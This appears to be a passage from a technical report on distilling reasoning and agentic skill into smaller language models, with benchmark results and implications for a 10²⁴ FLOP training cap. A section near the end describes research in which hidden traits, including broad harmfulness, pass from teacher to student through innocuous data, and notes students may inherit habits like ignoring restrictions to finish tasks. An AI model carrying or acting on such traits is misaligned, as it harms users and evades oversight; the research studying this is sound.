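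*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* measured pass@k for a range of models, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and checked some of the reasoning by hand. RL-trained models beat their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32B base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. DeepSeek's distilled 7B student, however, kept its lead over its base model. The researchers concluded that RL as then practised made existing skill more reliable but did not add to it. This limit may not always apply, since *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which longer and carefully controlled RL did expand what a model could solve.

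To find out why distillation differed, Kim and colleagues trained a small student only on a teacher's answers to questions that the base model could already sometimes solve. The student's accuracy rose but its pass@k did not, and it got worse at the hardest questions. DeepSeek's student, trained on 800,000 examples, improved on both measures. Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation expands what a student can solve only when the examples contain knowledge the student lacked. However, the two training sets also differed enormously in size, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause.

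In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could steer a base model into reasoning without retraining it. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds of behaviour, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found an adjustment to the base model's internal activity that pushed it towards that behaviour. Then they let the base model write, and applied an adjustment only where the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token.

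For models trained with RL, steering recovered about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model. For DeepSeek's distilled students, it recovered 11% on average, with nothing at the two smallest sizes and 15 to 20% at 14B and 32B. Venhoff and colleagues infer that distillation gives students new ways of reasoning. The pass@k results fit this inference, but steering could also recover less of the gap if R1's writing style is harder to reproduce that way.

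Two other results make it harder to attribute a distilled student's gains to the teacher's size. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way to train a model on expert solutions without a larger teacher. With 128 attempts per problem, the resulting model solved about as many problems as one distilled from Qwen3-235B. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that switching on a model's reasoning mode can by itself raise its pass@k on factual questions, so the model already had the knowledge. A distilled student's higher pass@k could likewise come partly from learning to think at length before it answers.

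The s1 and LIMO experiments don't settle whether training revealed an ability or taught one. Muennighoff and colleagues gave s1's starting model 64 attempts per problem, and it still could not match s1. But they took its most common answer each time, which misses correct answers that appear only rarely. Elicitation is still the better explanation for most of the gain in mathematics, because the number of examples mattered little and the starting model mattered a lot. Using a different teacher raised the AIME 2025 score from 26.7% to 50.0%, so the quality of the demonstrations also matters, whichever explanation is right.

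### Small students and agents

Both experiments used a fairly large student that had seen plenty of mathematics. Small students sometimes learn less from a strong teacher's long traces than from simpler material. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that this problem was greater for base models than for instruction-tuned ones, and usually smaller for models specialised in mathematics. A lack of background knowledge therefore probably explains part of it. *LIMR* (2025) suggests that RL can work better for small models than fine-tuning on worked solutions when data is limited.

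For agents, the results partly reverse. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a 7B model that answers questions by searching a set of documents. They extended pass@k to account for the number of search rounds allowed per attempt as well as the number of attempts. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. A model limited to one search per attempt can't reliably answer these, however many attempts it gets, because the second search depends on the result of the first.

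On 100 such questions, with 64 attempts of up to five rounds each, the original model solved 77, the RL-trained model 81 and a model fine-tuned on 200 expert trajectories only 73. The RL-trained model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model never did, and the fine-tuned model solved one that the RL-trained model never did. The differences are small and come from one model. The expert trajectories also came from the dataset's annotations rather than a stronger model, so the experiment tests imitation more than distillation. Still, the results suggest that copying a few correct runs can reduce the range of questions an agent can solve, while RL can extend it. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agents learned tasks too hard for their base model, using a form of RL in which the model writes down a strategy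 before acting on it.

A few examples can still help an agent a lot. *LIMI* (2025) reports that a model trained on 78 selected examples averaged 57.2% on coding, tool-use and scientific computing tasks, while a comparison model trained on 10,000 examples averaged 40.9%.

Elicitation fits best where the student already has the knowledge and needs a better procedure, as in school-competition mathematics at 32B parameters. It fits worst for facts, since a student can't work out a fact it never learned. Long agentic tasks probably need both elicitation and teaching, because planning and checking may be latent in a well-trained model, but it still has to learn how particular tools behave and how to recover when they fail.

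### What this means for a cap

The students in s1 and LIMO would both be illegal under the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty, because pre-training their base model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model trained on the same 18 trillion tokens could have at most about 9 billion parameters under that cap. Students of that size have more trouble learning from strong teachers, and the results for 32B models may not apply to them.

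If distillation mostly elicits ability a model already has, a compute cap would still be largely effective. A strong teacher could help developers get the most out of a small model, but not much more than it had learned in pre-training. That limit could still rise under the same cap. Ye and colleagues attribute the performance gap between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 mainly to better pre-training text, which a compute cap does not restrict. Larger models wrote some of Qwen2.5's text, so part of the ability it had before distillation may also have come from teachers.

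If elicitation took few resources, it would also be harder to judge what a model can do. Donoway and colleagues warn that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability. A regulator who tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before release would have found it mediocre at math, but anyone with 7 GPU-hours and the right thousand examples could have improved it. Limits on later training would have to be extremely low to prevent this.

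If distillation mostly transfers skill, the compute used on the teacher benefits the student, and the case for counting it is stronger. But the number of examples would be a poor basis for deciding how much to count. DeepSeek's 32B student learned from 800,000 R1 examples and s1.1 from only 1,000, yet they scored almost the same on AIME 2025.

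## Small agents trained on a larger model's trajectories

The students in s1 and LIMO only had to write out solutions, but an agent also has to use tools and react to the results. To copy that skill, a developer has a strong model carry out tasks in a working environment, records everything that happens and trains the student on the recordings. This is off-policy distillation, as with DeepSeek's students, but the training text includes actions and their results.

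### From recorded runs to training data

Like DeepSeek, the developer needs tasks with checkable results, such as fixing bugs that make a project's tests fail. The teacher attempts each task while the harness saves the run. The developer usually throws away the failed runs and fine-tunes the student on the rest.

Each run is a cycle of reasoning, action and observation, where the observation is whatever the tool returned. The student has to learn to produce the reasoning and the actions, but the environment will supply the observations. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, therefore leave the observations out of the loss, which is known as masking:

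loss = −Σₜ log p(rₜ, aₜ | x, all steps before t)

Here x is the task, and rₜ and aₜ are the reasoning and the action at step t. The earlier steps include their observations, so the student learns to respond to tool results without learning to write them. Masking saves little compute, because the model still has to process the masked text.

The table shows how this works in a short run by an agent that could search Wikipedia. One of Kang and colleagues' student models produced the run after training, but the teacher's runs have the same format.

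| Part of the run | Content | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Who founded the city where the founder of geometry lived? | No |
| Reasoning | Plan to find the founder of geometry, then the city, then the city's founder | Yes |
| Action | Search for "founder of geometry" | Yes |
| Observation | An entry on Euclid | No |
| Reasoning | The founder is Euclid, so look for where he lived | Yes |
| Action | Search for "where did Euclid live" | Yes |
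| Observation | A passage linking Euclid to Alexandria | No |
| Reasoning | Euclid lived in Alexandria, so look for its founder | Yes |
| Action | Search for "who founded Alexandria" | Yes |
| Observation | An entry naming Alexander the Great | No |
| Reasoning and action | Submit "Alexander the Great" | Yes |

Some developers also give some tokens more weight than others in training. In *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a software library that gives reasoning a weight of 1, tool calls a weight of 2 and tool results a weight of 0. They reason that a malformed tool call does more harm than imprecise prose.

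### Agents for search and mathematics

Kang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the teacher and four smaller models from the same family as students. Based on how much text Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on, all four students would be legal under the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty, but the teacher would not, so the experiment is a small-scale version of what might happen under a cap.

The teacher attempted 3,000 training questions once each: 1,000 from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that take two steps to answer, and 2,000 from the MATH collection. The teacher could search Wikipedia and run Python code. About 2,000 runs ended in a correct answer, and each student trained on those runs for two passes. Kang and colleagues then tested the students on new questions from the same two sources and on six other benchmarks. The table gives average scores over all eight benchmarks.

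| Model | Before, without tools | Before, with tools | After, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B student | 11.0 | 1.8 | 19.2 |
| 1.5B student | 20.3 | 7.9 | 28.0 |
| 3B student | 29.2 | 21.2 | 33.6 |
| 7B student | 33.2 | 36.5 | 39.9 |
| 32B teacher | 39.5 | 46.0 | – |

The small students became much better at using tools, partly because they had started out so bad at it. Before training, they often wrote code that would not run, and the three smallest did better without tools. The 3B student gained only about four points over its score without tools.

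The students still learned more from trajectories than from ordinary worked solutions. When Kang and colleagues trained the same students on the teacher's written reasoning without tools, their average scores were about six points lower at every size. The difference was largest on factual questions, where a small model can learn to look up facts it has little room to store. On HotpotQA, the 1.5B student scored 17.8% when trained without tools and 43.0% when trained as an agent.

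On MATH-500, the 3B student scored 62.8% without tools before training, but only 54.0% as an agent after training. It learned this weakness from the runs of its teacher, which scored 79.2% when it only reasoned and 69.2% as an agent.

### A coding agent

Software engineering takes many more steps. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) added bugs to 128 Python projects that had working tests. Some bugs came from a language model rewriting functions, others from mechanical code edits or from reversing past changes, and some tasks combined several bugs. *SWE-smith* kept only bugs that made at least one test fail, and used a language model to write a bug report for each task. This produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work.

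The teacher was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. Each attempt was limited to 75 steps and $2, so together they cost at most about $36,000. Yang and colleagues kept no more than three successful runs per task, because repeated runs of easy tasks made students worse. That left 5,016 trajectories, averaging 29 actions each. They had to rewrite Claude's tool calls in a simpler format, since training on the original format did not work.

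The student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, solved 6.8% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified before training and 40.2% afterwards, while the teacher solved 58.2%. Each training trajectory was at most 32,768 tokens long, and the student trained on each one at most three times, so fine-tuning took at most 1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Pre-training a 32B Qwen2.5 model took about 35,000 times as much.

Yang and colleagues also trained a smaller 7B model on 2,000 trajectories, and it did much worse, solving 15.2%. A model of this size is close to the largest that a 10²⁴ FLOP cap would allow if it were trained on as much text as Qwen2.5.

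Better data and a newer base model have since raised scores substantially. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), training on a larger collection of tasks from real projects raised a coding agent based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct from 22.0% to 64.0% on the same test. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for this one. A coding agent better than SWE-smith's teacher could therefore comply with a 10²⁴ FLOP cap, unless the cap also counted the compute used to train its teachers.

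### What failed runs can teach

Yang and colleagues discarded nearly two thirds of Claude's attempts because they had failed. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, 2026) checked 20 trajectories by hand and found that even in failed runs, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. They had a newer Claude model label each step in 5,000 failed runs from the SWE-smith collection, which cost $660, and masked the steps labelled harmful from the training loss. Those steps stayed in the student's context, so it could learn to recover from mistakes without being trained to make them.

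Their student was the same Qwen2.5-Coder model. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified it solved after training on different sets of runs.

| Training data | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5 |
| 5,000 failed runs, harmful steps masked | 29.7 |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5 |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9 |
| 5,000 successful runs and 5,000 failed runs with harmful steps masked | 32.2 |

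Masking beat training on the successes alone by only 1.3 points. Better labels might increase the gain, because the labelling model caught only 28% of the steps that people had marked as harmful.

More surprisingly, training on failed runs alone gave the student about 90% of the gain from successful runs. Since the teacher never solved these tasks, most of what the student learned must have been how to work, such as how to use the tools, find the relevant file and test a change. This fits the results for worked solutions, where training on wrong answers also produced most of the gain. It suggests that much of the improvement came from eliciting coding ability the student already had.

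The best score here is still eight points below SWE-smith's, even though the student model is the same and the number of successful runs is similar. The choice of runs and the details of training evidently matter too.

### How much of the teacher's skill passes on

A student's final score includes what it could do before training. A better measure of distillation is the share of the gap between student and teacher that it closes:

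share = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

For SWE-smith's 32B student, this is (40.2 − 6.8) / (58.2 − 6.8), or 65%. The table below applies the formula to tests from the training domain and to other tests. It also includes results from *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (Cao, Sathe and colleagues, 2026). They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 attempt 3,000 HotpotQA questions and 3,000 MATH problems, then trained eight small models on its successful runs.

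| Student | Experiment | Training domain | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Kang and colleagues | 50% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Kang and colleagues | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Kang and colleagues | 59% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Kang and colleagues | 46% | 30% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Cao and colleagues | 55% | 36% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Cao and colleagues | 50% | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | Cao and colleagues | 74% | 48% |
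| Gemma 3 4B | Cao and colleagues | 38% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cao and colleagues | 42% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Yang and colleagues | 65% | 5% |

Every student, including the three left out of the table, closed less of the gap outside its training domain than within it. Even the "other tests" were fairly familiar to the search and mathematics agents, since they involved the same tools and similar questions from different collections. The shares also make the smallest models look better than they are, because these models could not use the tools at first and so started near zero.

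Yang and colleagues trained SWE-smith's student only on Python tasks, then tested it on 300 bug reports from projects in nine other programming languages. It solved 8.4% of them, up from 6.5% before training, while Claude solved 43%. After looking at some of its runs, they suspected that it had become better at working through a task in steps but sometimes wrote Python-like code in files that were clearly in another language. More varied training data might help, since students trained on 700 runs did better on SWE-bench Verified when the runs came from more projects.

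Students also fell further behind on harder problems. Cao and colleagues' Qwen3 4B student reached 90% of GPT-4.1's score on the easier problems in Omni-MATH, a set of competition math problems, but only 66% on the harder ones. The Llama 8B and Gemma 4B students did slightly worse on the harder problems than they had before training.

### Agents that stall

The evidence on long tasks is mixed. SWE-smith's student model fixed 31 bugs after 40 or more steps. When it ended a run itself, its fix was correct 60% of the time, close to Claude's 63%, though the tasks it finished were probably easier. But in 53% of its failures it hit a step or cost limit, which Claude rarely did.

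Many of these runs got stuck. In more than a quarter of its runs, the student took the same kind of action at least ten times in a row, most often opening one part of a file after another instead of searching. Fewer than 4% of Claude's runs contained such a sequence. The student failed in 89% of its runs that contained one.

Cao and colleagues found the same problem in their small agents. They compared each step with every earlier step in the run and scored it by its closest match, so a score near 1 means the agent is repeating an earlier step almost exactly. Some students reached nearly 0.9. The difference between the students' scores and the teacher's grew as the students got smaller and the runs got longer. Successful runs by a strong teacher probably contain few examples of getting out of a loop, so a student trained only on them has little chance to learn how.

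Yang and colleagues tried to reduce repetition by adding warnings to the harness and making the student choose again when it kept repeating an action. The student repeated itself far less, but the share of bugs it fixed fell slightly, from 40.2% to 38.4%. The researchers suspect that the model repeats itself because the task is too hard for it.

Cao and colleagues changed the training instead. They had the student attempt each training question, and then trained it to prefer the teacher's run to its own by a margin that depended on how badly it had done:

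margin = c × [½ × (student's repetition − teacher's) + ½ × (1 if the answers differ, otherwise 0)]

The repetition term is zero if the student repeated itself less than the teacher, and c is a constant. This method raised average accuracy by 4.7 points in the training domain and 4.9 points outside it, compared with plain copying. The agents also used 21% fewer tokens.

It's less clear that the repetition penalty was responsible. For the Qwen3 4B student, plain copying averaged 74.2% in the training domain. Penalising only repetition gave 77.3%, only wrong answers 76.4%, and both 78.0%. Much of the gain may have come from letting the student learn from its own attempts, which show the situations it gets into.

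*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further in that direction. The student attempted each task, the teacher corrected only its first mistake, and the student then continued alone. With RL added afterwards, a 7B student performed about as well as its 72B teacher across 12 benchmarks. The shares for plain copying are therefore not an upper limit on what a small agent can get from a teacher.

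### What the harness supplies

Part of an agent's skill lies in its harness, which can keep track of where the agent has been, list the available actions and flag actions that have failed before. In *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents*, Choi, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested how much the harness matters in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. They used an 8B teacher and a 1.7B student. The table gives success rates in rooms the student had not seen during training.

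| Model | Without the harness's notes | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| Teacher | 38.1 | 51.5 |
| Student after standard on-policy distillation | 31.3 | 47.0 |
| Student after harness-aware distillation | 40.3 | 63.4 |

The notes raised the teacher's success rate by 13 points without extra training. A student that could use the notes gained even more, but ordinary distillation did not reliably teach this skill. Choi and colleagues' method compares the actions the teacher would take in each situation with and without the notes. Where they differ, the method trains the student to prefer the action based on the notes, unless that action contradicts the harness's records.

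The resulting student also recovered from more of its stalls (59.7%) than the untrained student (46.8%) or the teacher (47.0%). Students trained by four other methods recovered from between 18.8% and 50.0%. But in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, a 0.6B student completed only 9.4% of the tasks, while its 30B teacher completed 20.1%.

A teacher can even help a small agent without changing the agent's parameters. In *AgentDistill* (Qiu, Juan and colleagues, 2025), a strong model wrote programs while it solved tasks. Another strong model then made the programs more general, grouped similar ones and merged each group into a single tool that small agents could call. All three small models tested improved on questions about medical images and on a number puzzle.

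None of this would count toward a compute cap, because the harness and the tools use no training compute. A rule that counted learning from a teacher's outputs toward a student's cap would not apply to a model that had only been given the teacher's software. The skill is narrower, though, because a tool helps only with the kind of task it was written for.

### Habits and hidden traits

Students also learn the teacher's working habits from its trajectories. Yang and colleagues trained two 7B students on Claude's solutions to the same pool of tasks, but with different bug reports. One set of reports included a failing test, which let Claude skip writing a script to reproduce the bug. The student trained on those runs tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of 500 test tasks, compared with 379 for the other student.

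Kang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they started each of their teacher's runs with the first step of its ordinary reasoning. The teacher got better at hard mathematics, and the students' average scores rose by about one to two points, but the students also searched less and relied more on memory. Asked about the founder of geometry, one of these students recalled Euclid without looking him up and searched for where he had lived. It then followed a result about Euclid, Ohio, and answered that the city's founder was Moses Cleaveland.

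Filtering out failed runs does not remove habits like these if the teacher still gets the right answer. The same would be true of a more worrying habit, such as ignoring restrictions that get in the way of finishing a task.

A student can also pick up traits that aren't visible in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another test, the teacher had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. Students trained on its numbers gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations. The researchers found the same kind of transfer through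 code and reasoning traces.

The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the two start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs will not move the student away from the teacher. This explains why the content of the data matters so little and why the effect depends on a shared starting point.

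Hidden transfer is therefore unlikely in SWE-smith, which trained a Qwen model on Claude's trajectories. It is also unlikely whenever the student is much smaller than the teacher, because models of different sizes cannot start from the same parameters. The risk is greater when a company trains a model on outputs from another version of the same base model, as DeepSeek did when it fine-tuned V3-Base on reasoning from an R1 checkpoint.

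## Qwen3 and on-policy distillation

A student trained only on its teacher's successful runs, as SWE-smith's was, has little chance to learn what to do after a mistake. On-policy distillation instead trains the student in situations that its own actions lead to. Alibaba used the method in 2025 for the smaller models in its Qwen3 family, and developers of other large models have since adopted it.

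### Why errors grow with the length of a task

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without an error about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and 200 steps about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). But an agent can often recover from an error, so the harm depends on what it does next.

Suppose a student makes an error with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in a situation like those in the teacher's runs. In the worst case, the first error takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong too. In a task of T steps, a first error at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps. The chance that the first error comes at any particular step is at most ε, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

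ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

which grows with the square of T. If the student gets back on track after each error, the expected number is only ε × T. The table shows both cases for ε = 1%.

| Steps in the task | Runs without an error | Expected wrong steps, student recovers at once | Expected wrong steps, student never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5 | 11 |
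| 200 | 13% | 2 | 114 |

As the task gets five times longer, from 10 steps to 50, the last column grows about twentyfold. After that the growth slows, because a student can't make mistakes on more steps than the task has.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that this quadratic growth can affect any system that learns by copying an expert's runs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) offered a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learner first trains on the expert's runs. It then attempts the task itself, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. This repeats for many rounds. DAgger did better than earlier methods on a racing game and on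 Super Mario Bros.

With DAgger, the extra loss from the learner's mistakes is at most about u × T × ε, where u is the most loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows in proportion to T. If an error is permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The meaning of ε also changes in DAgger's bound, to the error rate in situations the learner reaches itself, which a weak learner may find harder to keep low.

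### When plain imitation is enough

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how well a learner can do after training on n complete expert runs. They assumed the loss that language models normally use. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

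expert's expected reward − learner's ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of behaviours the learner could represent. The formula does not include the length of the task. If a task can only succeed or fail, R is 1, and longer tasks need no more expert runs. A longer run contains more decisions to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer.

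The result requires a learner that uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. It also requires a predictable expert, but language models usually pick tokens partly at random. With a random expert, the gap shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, although for pass-or-fail tasks it still does not grow with length.

The most important condition for distillation is that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. Foster and colleagues met this condition in their experiments by giving the learner and the expert the same architecture. On a simulated walking task and an Atari game, how far the learner fell behind the expert did not depend on the length of the run. The gap did grow with length on a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complex network.

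A small student usually can't represent everything a large teacher does. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) give distillation as an example of this mismatch and prove that the mismatch can make the trained student worse than the best possible student of its size, by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the text. The result covers any training method that adds up a loss over individual tokens, including methods in which an expert supervises the learner's own attempts, so on-policy distillation isn't guaranteed to avoid the problem.

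On-policy distillation can still help a weak student. Foster and colleagues built a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to copy, but a mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner with only the expert's runs has to master the hard action, while one that can ask the expert for advice only needs to learn the correction. They call the example somewhat contrived, but small agents may face similar choices.

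### Scoring the student's own text

In the standard form of on-policy distillation for language models, the student writes an answer or carries out a task, and the teacher reads the result. At every position, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write the student's token. Training then makes the student's probabilities more like the teacher's. The usual loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

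loss = E [ Σₜ ( log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − log q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ) ]

In this formula, xₜ is the token at position t of the student's text, and x₁…xₜ₋₁ is everything before it, including the task. The student's probability for that token is p, the teacher's is q, and E is the average over many texts written by the student. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the token adds log 50, or about 3.9, to the loss. If the teacher gives it 60%, the token subtracts about 0.2.

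The ordinary divergence averages over the teacher's text instead, which matters when the student can't copy everything. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to start a solution in two ways, and the student always uses the first. The ordinary divergence is then infinite, because the student never writes something the teacher often does. The reverse divergence is only log 2, about 0.7, so it lets a small student settle on one good method.

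Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from an American AI company, illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student, a 4B model, treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The 235B teacher gave the highest penalties to the tokens that began the mistaken line of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed from that reasoning.

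In RL, by contrast, the student usually gets one grade for the whole answer. If all of its attempts fail, the student learns nothing from the RL method that DeepSeek used, whereas a teacher can still show which parts of a failed attempt were bad. But the teacher can only score what the student writes, so training on the reverse divergence will not introduce a useful approach that the student never tries. Developers therefore usually begin with some off-policy distillation.

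### Qwen3's small models

Alibaba trained its two flagship models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, in four stages after pre-training, two of them with RL. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it trained six smaller models by distillation instead. The smaller models first learned from text written by teacher models. Then each smaller model wrote its own answers, and Alibaba trained it to match the next-token probabilities of one of the two flagships on those answers.

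Alibaba also compared on-policy distillation with RL, using an 8B model that had already been through off-policy distillation. Both runs used only mathematics and programming problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
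| Followed by RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better on every test using a tenth of the GPU-hours. If the chips were as fast as DeepSeek's H800s and ran at full speed, its 1,800 GPU-hours would come to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.4% of the model's pre-training compute.

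The comparison excludes the compute used to train the teacher. For the 235B flagship, one of the RL stages raised the AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1% over 170 training steps. A developer without such a teacher would also need the compute for that stage, although the teacher's training compute per student falls as more students learn from it.

Alibaba also reports that distillation enlarged the set of problems the student could solve. With 64 attempts per problem, RL left the share of AIME problems solved unchanged, while distillation raised it from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 test and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 test. This agrees with the results for DeepSeek's 7B student, but each increase is only one extra problem.

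The next table covers the finished models. The compute figures assume that Alibaba trained every model on all 36 trillion tokens. The last column is the score on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, sometimes over several turns.

| Model | Pre-training (FLOP) | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3 × 10²³ | 10.7 | 27.9 | 46.4 |
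| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 × 10²³ | 48.3 | 40.1 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5 × 10²³ | 80.4 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6 × 10²³ | 73.8 | 55.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 76.0 | 62.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 79.3 | 64.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (teacher) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 85.7 | 71.1 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B (teacher) | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 81.4 | 68.4 | 70.3 |

Both teachers would exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty, but four of the six students would comply. One of the four, Qwen3-30B-A3B, came within three points of the 32B teacher on all three tests, with about a tenth of the teacher's pre-training compute. Part of this efficiency comes from the model's design, which uses few active parameters. Its base model was already nearly as good at mathematics as the 14B base model.

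Qwen3-4B scored 73.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.5% for DeepSeek's 7B student, although pre-training their base models took about the same amount of compute. The gap was larger on BFCL, which tests tool use. Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.6%, compared with 14.0% for DeepSeek's 1.5B student and 49.5% for its 14B student. On-policy distillation is only one possible reason for these gaps. Qwen3 also had newer pre-training data, and Alibaba had trained its teacher models to use tools, whereas DeepSeek's teacher, R1, could not use them.

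BFCL scores barely differ among the five largest models, so the test says little about long tasks, where stronger agents tend to pull ahead.

### The Thinking Machines replication

Thinking Machines Lab set out to reproduce Alibaba's result. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 problems with solutions written by another Alibaba model, which brought its AIME 2024 score to 60%. On-policy distillation on 77,000 problems then raised the score to 70% in about 150 training steps.

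The company counted 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the teacher and 8.2 × 10¹⁹ for the student. The two are nearly equal because a 32B teacher uses 2 × 32 = 64 billion FLOP to score each token, and an 8B student uses 2 × 8 = 16 billion to write it and 6 × 8 = 48 billion to train on it, which also adds up to 64 billion. Together they used about a ten-thousandth of the compute used to pre-train the student.

The company estimated that reaching 70% by off-policy distillation would have taken about 2 million problems. That would have used about 9 times as much compute as on-policy distillation if the teacher's solutions already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. Both figures could be too high or too low, because they assume that off-policy scores would have kept rising at the same rate, which the company did not test.

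The teacher in this run was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than the 32B model, although the company counted the compute as if it had used the larger one. The replication therefore confirms that the method takes little compute, but it doesn't show that skill passed directly from a large model to a small one. Qwen3-8B had itself been distilled from the flagships, so a rule that counted only the immediate teacher would miss the flagships' compute.

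In another experiment, the company trained a model with RL and then used it to teach a fresh copy of its own base model. The copy matched its teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer training steps than RL had taken, and with 50 to 100 times less compute. The company attributes this to RL spending most of its compute searching for strategies that work, whereas a student can learn a strategy without repeating the search. This supports counting some of the teacher's compute toward the student's total, which otherwise leaves out the search the student benefits from.

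The training set can also be tiny. One student attempted a single mathematics problem 5,120 times, with the teacher scoring every attempt, and came close to the teacher's AIME score.

### Agents that act over many turns

When the student is an agent, the harness runs its tool calls as usual, and the teacher scores each piece of reasoning and each action given everything before it. *TurnOPD* (2026) notes that an early action changes what the student sees later, and therefore the situations in which the teacher has to score it.

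This creates a new difficulty, because the student's mistakes can lead to situations unfamiliar to the teacher too. *TCOD* (2026) found that the teacher gave the student's tokens lower probabilities as the number of turns increased, until its scores became unreliable. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports the same drift, which longer training did not fix. The teacher can also be wrong. Choi and colleagues describe a teacher recommending actions that required an object the agent was not holding.

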